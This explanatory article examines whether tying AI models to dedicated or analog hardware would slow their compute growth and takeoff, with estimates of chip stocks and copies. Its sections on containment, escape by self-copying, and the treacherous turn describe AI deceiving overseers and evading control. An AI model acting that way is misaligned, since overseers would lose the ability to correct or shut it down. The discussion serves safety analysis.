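# Tying AI models to dedicated hardware: would it limit how fast they gain compute?

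## What does it mean to tie an AI to its hardware?

Tying an AI model to its hardware means making the model able to run only on particular chips, or making particular chips able to run only that model. Most AI models in use today are not tied in either way. Developers store a model as a file of numbers, which can run on any suitable general-purpose chip with enough memory. These chips are programmable and can train and run many different models. Some people who write about AI safety consider this dangerous because a model can gain a lot of computing power as soon as somebody finds it more chips. They suggest using dedicated hardware, meaning chips that can run only one model or one family of models. Engineers can tie a model to hardware in several different ways, and what the tie would prevent depends on the method.

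### Weights, training and inference

A current AI model is a neural network, a set of simple processing units in layers, with connections from each layer to the next. Each connection has a strength, a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, explains that during training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes on its training data, so that it does better. The weights of the trained model hold what it knows. The first stage of training a leading model takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

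Inference is the use of a trained model, such as when someone asks a chatbot to plan a trip, and it does not change the model's weights. Training and inference both need compute, which can mean either the processing capacity available to an AI system or the total number of operations it uses. Extra compute at inference can make the same weights perform better, because many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer and do better on hard problems when they can write more of it.

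Inference consists mostly of multiplication and addition. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) counts the multiplications that Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, needs to produce one token (a word or a piece of a word). The chip multiplies by each of the model's roughly 1.72 billion weights once. Relating the new token to some 16,000 earlier ones takes another 1.88 billion multiplications, for a total of about 3.6 billion, each with an addition. The model's weights fill about two gigabytes. *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the largest current models at around a trillion weights, which at one byte each would fill a terabyte, the capacity of an ordinary hard drive.

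This arithmetic doesn't depend on which particular chip does it. Software sends the chip the model's operations one after another, and the chip fetches the weights from memory as it needs them. Every chip with the same file and software does the same thing. Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA (Anthropic, 2026). Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* that Claude was running on a million of the Amazon chips by October 2025.

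The same model file can give slightly different results on different chips, although it is usually said to run "identically" everywhere. Chips round the result of each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different chips add up long sums in different orders. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran seven calculations on three NVIDIA chips of different designs, using an existing method for reducing such differences. None of the seven gave exactly the same bits on all three chips. The differences were minute, but when two candidate tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the two texts diverge from there. When Cooper and colleagues fixed the order of the additions in advance, the three chips gave exactly the same bits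 on every calculation they tried. The weights were the same throughout, so these differences are a nuisance for auditors and software testers but no real obstacle to running one model in many places.

Moving a model between makes of chip takes engineering work and can go wrong. In August 2025, a faulty configuration on Anthropic's servers that use Google chips corrupted some of Claude's output for several days (InfoQ, 2025). Anthropic optimises Claude separately for each platform and holds every version to what it calls "strict equivalence standards".

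### What a manufacturer can fix in a chip

A model has weights and an architecture, meaning the number and size of its layers and the operations that connect them. Chips differ in how much of the model the manufacturer builds into the circuits.

A graphics processing unit (GPU), the standard chip for AI, has no model architecture or weights built in, and its owner can change both at any time. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are more specialised. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide for the US Congress, describes them as built for narrower tasks than an ordinary processor handles. They still count as general-purpose for the question of tying a model to hardware, because they train and run models from different companies.

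The owner of a chip built for one architecture has less of this freedom, and can load new weights only for a model with the same structure. How restrictive this is depends on how broadly the designer defines the architecture. In 2024 the start-up Etched announced a chip with the transformer built in. Most leading models are transformers, so the chip would suit many of them, though the company said it could not run older image generators or the protein-folding model AlphaFold 2. The design that Manohararajah and Thangarasa propose is much narrower because it fixes the exact layout of one small model. Even with that design, a model for a new task needs a new training run but not a new chip.

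A chip built for one set of weights lets its owner change almost nothing about the model. Taalas, another start-up, has made one with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, wired into the circuits. The owner can adjust how much text the model takes in at once and can attach low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that alter the model's behaviour, but cannot change the underlying weights. Running a different model requires a different chip. Taalas's Ljubisa Bajic writes in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the company can have a new model in silicon two months after receiving it.

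Companies design such chips to save energy and time, apparently not for safety. Manohararajah and Thangarasa found that a current NVIDIA GPU running Qwen3-1.7B used 391 to 1,120 times the energy that the model's arithmetic strictly requires, depending on how many users shared it. This ratio should not be read as typical, because they work for a company that is designing the alternative, and a small model with few users is a poor fit for a large GPU. A comparison within a single design may be more informative. *Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic* (2026) compares hard-wired and loadable weights for an experimental superconducting chip. The loadable version needs 6.8 to 11 times as much logic, plus storage for the weights.

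A chip with wired-in weights can do inference only. Somebody has to train the model first, and at present that happens on general-purpose chips.

### Four degrees of binding

A model can be tied to hardware in two other ways. One is to keep ordinary digital chips but scramble the weights, so that they work only with a secret held by the right chip. The other is to abandon digital circuits and let the model depend on the physical quirks of a single device. With these included, the methods range from a loose tie to a very tight one.

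| Degree of binding | Copying the model | Updating it | Moving it to other hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture fixed in the chip | Easy: the weights are an ordinary file | Yes, with new weights for the same architecture | Yes, to a GPU or to any chip with that architecture |
| Weights locked by a secret | The file copies but does not work without the secret | Yes, if the owner locks the new weights to the chip | Only if the owner locks the weights again for the new chip |
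| Weights wired in | Only by making another chip, unless a file exists elsewhere | Small add-ons; anything more needs a new chip | Only by carrying the chip, unless a file exists elsewhere |
| Weights inseparable from one analog device | No: another device can only learn to imitate it | Yes, by further learning on the device | Only by carrying the device |

A chip built for one architecture can run only that kind of model, but the model can still run on other hardware. A transformer that runs on a transformer-only chip will also run on a GPU, though more slowly. Wiring the weights into the chip has much the same effect. The Taalas chip can run only Llama 3.1 8B, but anyone can download that model and run it on other hardware. Wiring therefore confines a model only if no usable file of the weights remains outside the chips. The developer will normally still have such a file, because it was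 needed to make the chips. The term "hard-wired model" can easily make a model sound more confined than it is.

A lock changes the model itself. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) describes locks based on a "fingerprint", a trait of the authorised hardware that other hardware does not share and that an outsider would struggle to guess. The lock uses this fingerprint to transform the weights, and only the transformed version is stored. The authorised chip reverses the transformation as it runs the model, while on any other chip the file is useless. Some fingerprints belong to a single chip and others to a whole product line. For example, one method counts the clock cycles a chip takes to add numbers repeatedly, and two different NVIDIA cards of the same generation gave the same count. A lock based on that count would let the model spread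 to every such card. Clifford and colleagues also say that none of their mechanisms provides security on its own.

Analog hardware ties an AI to its machine most tightly. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) explains that an analog computer represents values as physical quantities, such as voltages or currents, while a digital computer uses binary digits. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton describes a learning system that exploits the quirks of the particular analog device it runs on. Hinton calls such computation mortal because whatever the system learned would be useful only on that device and would be lost when the device failed.

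A model is tightly tied to a device when it learns on that device and the learning depends on the device's peculiarities. Using analog circuits is not enough by itself. Wright and colleagues imagine analog devices, including a block of finely structured glass, that are manufactured with the weights of an already trained model built in. They expect new versions about once a year. A factory could presumably make many such blocks from one design, so they belong with the wired-in models in the table, despite the unusual material.

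None of the four prevents distillation, in which a developer questions a "teacher" model, records its answers, and trains a "student" model to imitate them. The developer doesn't need the teacher's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. According to USCC, the student usually remains less powerful than the teacher. The original model can therefore stay tied to its hardware while a somewhat weaker imitation runs on ordinary GPUs.

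### In what sense a tied model would be human-like

The idea of tying an AI to its hardware is based on a comparison with the human brain. In a conventional computer, hardware and software are separate, so the owner can replace either one and keep the other. *The hardware is the software* (Lavdevant, Wright and colleagues, 2023) argues that brains have no such division. A human brain has roughly 10^14 synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells pass signals, and what a person has learned is stored in that tissue. Nobody knows how to copy it into another brain. People pass on knowledge by teaching, which Hinton describes as "a slow and painful process". Nor can anyone quickly give a brain ten times as many neurons.

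Digital models escape both limits. A developer that gets ten times as many chips can immediately run about ten times as many copies of a model, or let the existing copies reason for longer, though making the model's network larger requires a new training run. Hinton points out that thousands of copies can also learn together, by each studying different data and then averaging the changes to their weights. A company that hires ten times as many people gains capacity too, but each recruit arrives with a separate education and has to learn the job from the others.

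A mortal model would share both of the brain's limits, while a hard-wired model would share them only in part. Nobody can add circuits to a finished chip, but the factory can make a thousand more chips containing exactly the same knowledge, which human reproduction can't do.

Tying an AI to its hardware makes it physically more like a brain, but doesn't give it human-like values or reasoning. The *Neuromorphic AI* entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place, covers AI that copies most of its functionality from the brain. It describes such AI as less safe than whole brain emulation, a detailed simulation of a human brain, partly because it lacks a faithful replication of human values. So even a design that borrows heavily from the brain may fail to reproduce human values, and wiring a language model's weights into silicon does not add them. An accurate whole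 brain emulation would presumably think and care about things much as a person does, but it would be software, which its owner could copy onto as many computers as were available.

### Takeoff, overhang and jumps

The case for dedicated hardware is mostly about the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. A short takeoff would leave people little time to notice problems and respond.

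Compute overhang is existing compute that a new AI system could start using immediately. Suppose a developer finishes a much more useful model while a million suitable chips are running older ones. The developer can switch those chips to the new model without waiting for a factory to make more. Moving existing chips from one use to another is called reallocation, and dedicated hardware might block it.

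A capability jump is a gain in what AI can do that is much larger than the recent trend would predict. An overhang could cause one, since a model that suddenly has far more compute may be able to do far more. A better training method could also cause a jump, even if the number of chips stayed the same.

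## What is the argument, and who has made it?

Nobody seems to have published the whole argument for dedicated hardware in one place. Parts of it appear in a paper from 2018, in remarks by Geoffrey Hinton and in comments on LessWrong, and some of these writers were worried about something other than the speed of takeoff. Assembled from those parts, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI can rise to dangerous ability very quickly only if it gains much more compute very quickly.
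2. A model on general-purpose chips can gain it, because somebody (possibly the model itself) can turn existing chips over to the model.
3. A model bound to dedicated hardware can use only the hardware that a factory has made for it.
4. Making hardware is slow, and outsiders can see it happening.
5. Binding a model to its hardware therefore slows its rise and gives people time to respond.

The conclusion applies only to the model tied to dedicated hardware. If another developer has an equally capable model running on GPUs, that model can still gain compute quickly, so the argument also needs a reason to think nobody will build one.

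### The evidence that bears on each premise

Premise 1 is false if an AI can improve a great deal on the chips it already has. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which models AI that speeds up its own development, compares the compute that the available infrastructure can supply (C_phys) with the compute needed to run an AI of a given capability (C_req). When C_req is larger than C_phys, the AI may exist as a design but nobody can deploy it. The paper considers three cases for spare capacity. In the middle case, compute runs short somewhere between human-level AI and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and the transition takes longer, which supports the premise. However, better algorithms can reduce C_req, so AI could also advance without more chips. Dedicated hardware limits C_phys for one model but does not stop C_req from falling.

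There is little doubt about the mechanism in premise 2, since Anthropic already runs Claude on three makes of chip. The uncertainties are how many suitable chips a new model could get within days or weeks, and how much more it could do with them.

Premise 3 is only as good as the binding, and a leftover file of the weights or a distilled imitation would get around it.

As for premise 4, custom chips normally take years to develop, but *AI baked into silicon* (2026), a blog post about Taalas, explains that the company changes only two of about 100 layers to put a different model on its chip, which is why it can do so in two months. Producing a million such chips would presumably take much longer, so the premise may still hold, but the delay would then come almost entirely from the factory's limited capacity rather than from design. The claim that outsiders would notice needs separate evidence.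 A chip factory would notice a very large order, but a government might hear of it only if someone is required to report it.

Premise 5 assumes that people would put the extra time to good use, which is mostly a question about alignment research.

### A hardware cap at human level

The earliest reasonably full version of the argument is in Trazzi and Yampolskiy's *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018). They proposed limiting the hardware of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a person's, so that it would be no more capable than an average human. They worried that AI tends to pass human performance soon after reaching it. In the game of Go, for example, programs went from strong amateur to superhuman within months.

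Trazzi and Yampolskiy started from estimates that a brain stores at most 10^15 bits and performs at most 10^17 operations per second, but they recommended a much tighter limit on storage. They thought more than ten gigabytes would be unsafe because the AGI could keep an offline copy of Wikipedia and would have all human knowledge at hand. This figure is now outdated. Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model whose weights fill about two gigabytes, fits under the limit and is not an AGI, while the largest current models need about a hundred times what the limit allows. Anyone setting such a cap has to guess in advance how much hardware intelligence requires, and may guess too high or too low.

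They acknowledged that an AI with a cap on its operations per second could not think much faster than people, but might still think much better. The brain may be an inefficient design, in which case an AGI could do more than a person with the same number of operations. The cap also would not restrict an AGI that could "just buy computing power online". To prevent that, they relied on software measures, such as a hard-coded rule against self-modification or encryption of the AGI's source code. They argued that an AGI of merely human intelligence would lack the skill to talk people into removing these measures. They also conceded that preventing self-improvement might be very difficult, and that a system so heavily constrained might not be generally intelligent.

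Trazzi and Yampolskiy proposed capping how much hardware an AGI has, rather than binding it to particular hardware. Binding would close the gap that worried them, since a model gains nothing by renting chips it can't run on. They did suggest a brain-like computer architecture, but mainly because an ordinary processor's clock speed has no clear equivalent in the brain, which makes it hard to set a human-level limit. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020) later described their hardware restrictions as "substrate management", a name that would suit binding too.

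### AGI that needs special hardware anyway

Other writers asked whether AGI might come to depend on unusual hardware without anyone choosing that outcome. In January 2021, *Poll* (Kokotajlo and Nabeshima, 2021) asked LessWrong readers which variables matter most for how AI turns out. The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes suggested how dependent AGI will be on "idiosyncratic hardware". His examples ranged from a custom chip that runs the AGI perhaps 10% faster than widely available hardware to a room-sized quantum computer that runs it a trillion times faster and that only one company knows how to make. His answer appears on the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong, under the title *Which variables are most important for predicting and influencing how AI goes?*

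Byrnes was thinking about who could run AGI. If it needed a strange new chip, governments might have some hope of controlling access for the couple of years before somebody stole, reverse-engineered or reinvented the chip. Byrnes called even this "pretty far-fetched". Scarce chips would also limit how fast the AGI could expand, but Byrnes doesn't make that argument in the answer.

Another participant doubted that the variable would vary much, and offered to bet that custom hardware would give less than a tenfold speedup over what the major AI companies use. The Taalas chip seems to count against this. According to *AI baked into silicon*, it generates 17,000 tokens per second, roughly 74 times as many as the 230 or so from an NVIDIA H200 GPU. The comparison uses a small model that Taalas compressed heavily, so it's hard to say what the ratio would be for a leading model. A model can also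 run much faster on custom hardware without depending on it. Llama 3.1 8B is much slower on a GPU than on the Taalas chip but still perfectly usable there.

The most detailed description of AGI on special hardware is a LessWrong comment from 2022 or later. It replied to *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, a post online by June 2022 in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky challenged readers to write down principles for an AGI that would carry out a limited task without destroying the world. The commenter imagined an AGI whose algorithm is too inefficient to run on general-purpose hardware. Engineers load its program into read-only memory from outside, so the AGI can neither read nor rewrite its own code. It has no permanent storage, so a power cut erases whatever it has learned since it was switched on. The owners can set the clock rate low enough for people to keep pace with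 it easily. Governments control the hardware as they control missile components, and a thief who stole the program would have nothing to run it on.

This comment comes closest to the numbered argument, though it too is largely about containment. The commenter saw the main question as whether AGI will run on general-purpose hardware, and guessed that it would not, citing companies' spending on specialised AI chips, including Google's TPUs. That is weak evidence, because TPUs are still general-purpose chips in the sense that matters here. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It gives a 75% chance that one high-end retail machine of January 2023 could run a human-level AGI, once developers had spent a few years making the algorithm efficient. Both are guesses, but the leading models of 2026 run on chips that manufacturers sell in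 very large numbers, so AGI is unlikely to depend on rare hardware unless somebody ties it to that hardware on purpose.

### Hinton's analog suggestion

The best-known proponent of a similar idea is Hinton, who suggested to Steven Levy of *Wired* in 2023 that AI would be less dangerous on analog hardware. *Geoffrey Hinton Has a New Idea For AI Safety*, a short article from Weights & Biases, a company that sells tools to AI developers, presents the idea as a protection against theft and proliferation, because a bad actor couldn't simply take the weights from a good actor's system and use them in another.

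Hinton's own lecture abstracts from that year instead emphasize how efficiently digital copies share what they learn. *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, makes this point in describing his May talk, "Two Paths to Intelligence". By November, Hinton was using it to explain why chatbots such as GPT-4 can learn "thousands of times more than any one person". In a later podcast, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he estimated that copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange around a trillion bits.

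Neither abstract recommends analog hardware as a safety measure. They conclude that digital computation is probably far better at acquiring knowledge, partly because the standard method of training neural networks scales better than any procedure yet found for analog devices. So Hinton's suggestion to Levy amounts to choosing analog hardware because it is weaker. His suggestion also has nothing to do with how long factories take to make chips, and it would be a mistake to cite him as an advocate of the full numbered argument.

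In February 2023, before the interview, a LessWrong user, the gears to ascension (2023), in *Hinton*, discussed an earlier talk about "mortal" hardware. The user doubted that it would be as uncopyable as Hinton claimed, because somebody could scan the chip and then use distillation to correct errors in the copy. The user also worried that very efficient analog hardware might exceed human intelligence per watt sooner than digital chips would. If so, the hardware that made an AI hard to copy could also speed up the rise that binding is supposed to slow.

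### Copying, growing and merging

These versions differ partly because they concern different abilities of a model: copying itself, enlarging itself, and merging what its copies learn. A model could lack any one of these and still have the others.

A model copies itself when it gets a working set of its weights onto another machine. People could then switch off the original without getting rid of the AI. In *Jeremy Kalfus's Shortform*, Kalfus expects hard-wired chips to reduce this risk to "near-zero", though one reader found that claim much too confident. But a single stolen copy is no more capable than the original, and it isn't growing if it has only one machine to run on.

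The numbered argument is about a model's ability to enlarge, meaning to gain compute. A model can enlarge without escaping, because its developer can give it more compute through ordinary reallocation.

Merging, the averaging of weight changes that Hinton describes, can speed up learning without more chips, so limiting chip production would not prevent it.

Each way of binding a model to hardware blocks a different combination of the three abilities. A lock stops a thief from using a stolen file, but the developer can lock the same weights to a hundred thousand more chips, and the model then gains compute as fast as it would without the lock. A hard-wired model can gain compute only when a factory makes more of its chips, and its copies have little to merge except, in principle, their small add-on weights. A model that has learned on one analog device comes closest to lacking all three abilities.

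### Does this count as alignment?

An AI is usually called aligned if it is trying to do what people want. Binding a model to dedicated hardware limits what it can do but does not change its aims, so it does not make the model aligned. For example, a model that deceives its users when it runs on a GPU will still deceive them when it runs on a chip with the same weights wired in.

An older set of terms fits dedicated hardware better. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) distinguishes "goal safety", which means building safe goals into an AI's software, from "takeoff limits", which restrict an AI's ability to improve itself repeatedly. It uses "containment" for anything that restricts an AI's effect on the world enough to keep it from gaining a decisive advantage. Dedicated hardware would be a takeoff limit rather than goal safety, and it would also be a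 form of containment if it worked well enough.

Most of the people who have proposed something like binding would probably accept that it doesn't address an AI's aims. The LessWrong commenter rejects the idea of aligning an AGI and wants engineers to treat it as an adversary. Hinton ends the November abstract by saying that the most urgent research question in AI is how to ensure that digital superintelligences "never want to take control", and a change of hardware doesn't answer that. Trazzi and Yampolskiy are a partial exception, since they also wanted to give an AGI human biases, including one that would make it keep its initial values. That part of their proposal concerns aims, but it is software and would work the same on any chip.

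If nobody can fully specify good behaviour, limits that don't depend on an AI's aims are useful. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that any specification of an ambiguous concept such as "harm" will be incomplete, and proposes physically enforced bounds that hold whatever the software is doing.

Supporters of binding can also reply that it helps alignment indirectly. An AI that grows slowly and exists in limited numbers gives researchers longer to discover that its aims are wrong, and does less damage in the meantime. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) includes a model of takeoff that partly supports this. At full speed, a developer in the model spends half its compute on making AI more capable and 5% on safety, and takeoff lasts 18 months. If the developer slows down, safety researchers know more by the time AI reaches each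 level of capability, which lowers the risk of catastrophe at that level. But AI also stays at each level for more months, and every month carries some risk, so slowing down helps only if the added knowledge reduces risk by more than the extra months increase it. Compute also keeps growing in the meantime. If factories kept making GPUs while the leading models were bound to their own hardware, anyone who later gave up binding would have a larger stock of chips available.

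Extra time may also do little to expose an AI that hides its aims. Trazzi and Yampolskiy discuss the "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for the moment when an AI that has behaved well under observation decides it is strong enough to stop. A hardware limit might postpone that moment for years, and the AI would look safe throughout. Trazzi and Yampolskiy wanted supervisors to see clearly what the AI was computing, with logs it couldn't erase. The value of the extra time depends heavily on whether tools like these work.

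Correcting a fault could be harder on dedicated hardware. A developer can replace a faulty model on GPUs by loading new weights, but *AI baked into silicon* points out that the maker of a hard-wired chip cannot send out an update if the model proves biased or dangerous. The developer can still switch off chips in its own data centre, but not those in consumer devices, so safety testing for consumer chips has to find the problem before manufacture.

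## How fast can a model on general-purpose chips gain compute?

A model on general-purpose chips can gain a great deal of compute within hours or days if its developer reassigns chips from other work to it. Renting another company's chips probably takes weeks or months, and waiting for new ones takes longer. A model that takes machines without permission might act quickly, but it would struggle to get more than a tiny fraction of the compute its developer already has. These times are rough estimates because developers seldom publish them, but the figures for how many chips exist and who uses them are much more reliable.

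### The world's stock of AI chips

The research group Epoch AI counts AI chips in H100-equivalents, named after the NVIDIA GPU that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts each chip by comparing its peak 8-bit operations per second with the H100's, so a million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. The stock is certainly larger now, because the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). Shipments of Google's TPUs alone came to two million H100-equivalents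 in the third quarter of 2026 (You, *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*).

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. The companies that develop the leading models often rent their chips, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) separately estimates how much compute each developer uses. Its median estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). These add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably running. The rest did work such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see, generating images, and running smaller companies' language models.

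Much of the remainder could in principle run a leading model instead, but a developer could gain only so much compute this way. If OpenAI had obtained every AI chip running at the end of 2025, it would have had about nine times as much compute as before. Anthropic, in the same position, would have had about 13 times as much. A particular model's compute can grow far more, because a new model may start on a very small share of its developer's chips.

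### Reassigning chips the developer already has

In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and development and serving users (inference), with almost 900,000 H100-equivalents for each, according to Epoch AI. If OpenAI had used all its research and development chips for inference, it could have roughly doubled its inference capacity. A new model that started on 1% of the inference chips could increase its compute a hundredfold just by replacing older models.

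A developer also has a lot of compute available when it finishes training a model. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. The chips that trained the model can therefore run thousands of copies of it as soon as training ends, which is the simplest case of compute overhang.

Copying the weights takes very little time. A link that carries 100 gigabits per second can move a terabyte, about the size of the largest open models, in 80 seconds, and machines that have received the file can pass it on to others. Setting up and testing the software takes longer, but developers do this for every release. If the model already runs on that make of chip, a reasonable guess is that it could be running on the new machines in a few hours to a few days. Moving to another make could take considerably longer.

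The main drawback of reassigning chips is losing the work they were doing. A developer that moves its research chips to inference gives up experiments, and one that moves chips away from paying customers gives up revenue. It would probably accept those losses only if the new model was much more valuable than the old work. An AI that could do useful AI research might be that valuable.

The RSA factoring records of September 2026 show that AI chips can be used for work very different from their usual tasks. Each RSA challenge number is the product of two large primes, and people factor these numbers to test the security of a common kind of encryption. The record had been 829 bits since 2020, until Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, which has 260 digits, or 862 bits (Cook, *New RSA number factored*). Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number 16 days later. *RSA-896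 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that AI coding agents adapted existing open-source software to GPUs and ran it on idle machines. Lu used Cognition's agent Devin, and Weis used Claude.

The GPUs needed only new software to factor numbers, a task unrelated to neural networks. Switching them from one language model to another should be much easier. The records also show that some companies have idle GPUs even while chips are scarce. They are not evidence that an AI could seize such machines, since Lu and Weis presumably had permission to use them.

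### How many copies a cluster can run

A rough calculation shows what a reassigned cluster could do. Suppose that a developer has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and that the chips achieve 10% of this peak in practice. This is a large cluster but no longer an unusual one: SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre already had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, according to Epoch AI, and the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since. Together the chips perform

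100,000 × 10^15 × 0.1 = 10^19 operations per second.

Suppose also that the model has 10^11 active parameters, meaning the weights that it uses for any one token. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights each time. At one multiplication and one addition per active weight, a token takes about 2 × 10^11 operations. The cluster then produces

10^19 / (2 × 10^11) = 5 × 10^7 tokens per second.

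At 50 tokens per second for each copy, this is enough for a million copies.

"Copies" here means separate streams of work, such as a million conversations or a million agents each working on its own task. One stored set of weights can serve many streams, so the cluster does not need to store the weights a million times.

Usage figures for OpenAI give almost the same result as the example. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was running its models on about 480,000 H100-equivalents. It also estimated, from the number of ChatGPT messages and a guess at their length, that GPT-5 generated about 20 trillion tokens a day. That is 4.8 × 10^7 tokens per second for every 100,000 H100-equivalents. The close match is partly luck, because an H100's peak for 8-bit operations is about twice the 10^15 assumed above, but the example seems to have the right order of magnitude.

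The result varies a good deal with the inputs. Epoch AI assumed that chips achieve between 5% and 30% of their peak performance during inference, and estimated that GPT-5 has between 50 billion and 300 billion active parameters. Applying those ranges to the example gives the following numbers.

| Change to the example | Copies at 50 tokens per second |
|---|---|
| None | 1 million |
| Chips achieve 5% of peak | 500,000 |
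| Chips achieve 30% of peak | 3 million |
| 50 billion active parameters | 2 million |
| 300 billion active parameters | 330,000 |
| 5% of peak and 300 billion active parameters | 170,000 |
| 30% of peak and 50 billion active parameters | 6 million |
| 300,000 chips instead of 100,000 | 3 million |

A million copies of a model could do about as much as 180,000 to 1.8 million people working at the same time, but only on tasks that the model can do at all. This assumes that each copy produces 50 tokens per second, or 180,000 tokens per hour. On software tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. Epoch AI estimated that all of OpenAI's inference chips could run the equivalent of seven million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. That interval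 is too wide to rely on any single number, but even its low end is far more than the roughly 10,000 people whom Epoch AI thought the leading AI labs employed.

### The limits set by memory and networking

The calculation so far counts only arithmetic, but fetching the weights from memory can take longer. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active for each token. The model runs on a rack of 72 linked NVIDIA GPUs and takes up 500 gigabytes at half a byte per weight. The rack can read 576 terabytes per second from memory, so reading all the weights once takes about 0.9 milliseconds.

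The rack has to read the weights again for every step of the output. If it served one user at a time, most of its capacity for arithmetic would sit idle while it waited for data. Operators therefore serve many users together, so that the rack reads the weights once per step and computes the next token for everyone. If each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back, the rack spends more time moving data than doing arithmetic when it serves fewer than about 870 users at once. Beyond that number, arithmetic is the limit, and adding users no longer raises the total output.

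Some of the data is different for each user. As a model works through a text, it stores intermediate results so that it doesn't have to compute them again for every new token. For about 8,500 tokens of text, this store takes up around 265 megabytes per user, and the rack has to read the store for each token it produces. The store grows in proportion to the text, so an agent working with 128,000 tokens of code and notes would need about four gigabytes.

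Epoch AI adjusted its calculation to match 111 test runs and concluded that one rack could produce about 400,000 tokens per second for the shorter requests. At that rate, 100,000 of these GPUs could support about 11 million copies at 50 tokens per second. This is more than the million in the first example because the chips are much faster and the model has only a third as many active weights. The simple formula, with 10% of peak, would have given 31 million. It leaves out the work of reading users' text and most of the delays from memory and communication.

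When each request contains 128,000 tokens of input, the same chips produce about 40 times fewer output tokens, which would reduce the number of copies further, to fewer than 300,000. This lower figure is probably the better estimate for software engineering and research, the work that matters most to takeoff, because they often involve a lot of text.

Networking matters because a large model doesn't fit on one chip. Each GPU in the rack has about 186 gigabytes of memory, so at least three have to split the 500 gigabytes of weights and exchange results for every token. The test runs suggest the rack achieves only about 30% of its theoretical memory speed, a figure that includes time lost to communication between GPUs. A developer can run many copies of the model with fast links only inside the group of chips that holds each copy. Training one large model normally requires fast links across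 the whole cluster, although Barnett points out that companies keep publishing better methods for training across separate sites.

Operations per second are therefore a poor guide to how many copies of a model a chip can run. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) adds memory and communication between chips to the comparison. Using this kind of measure, Li reported in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for agentic work, in which models carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. The number of copies the world's chips could run seems to be growing considerably faster than the count of H100-equivalents.

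### Renting or buying more

A developer that is already using all its own chips can rent someone else's. By May 2026, Anthropic had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone had about 300,000 H100-equivalents by then, equal to a quarter of all the compute Anthropic had been using at the end of 2025. The chips were already installed, and xAI, a direct competitor, had been using them, so the transfer required a contract and new software but no construction.

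Such deals depend on the few companies that have spare chips, and those companies don't have many. The hourly price of GPU time rose about 30% during 2026, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to OpenAI's and Anthropic's demand for compute. A developer with a much better model could presumably outbid other users, but existing contracts would slow it down, and the owners might want the chips for their own models.

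New chips take longer to get. Buyers first have to wait for delivery, and demand still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The hardware then has to be installed. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months for this, and by the end of the year it had cut the time to weeks. A single chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, so 100,000 of them cost billions, not including buildings or power supplies.

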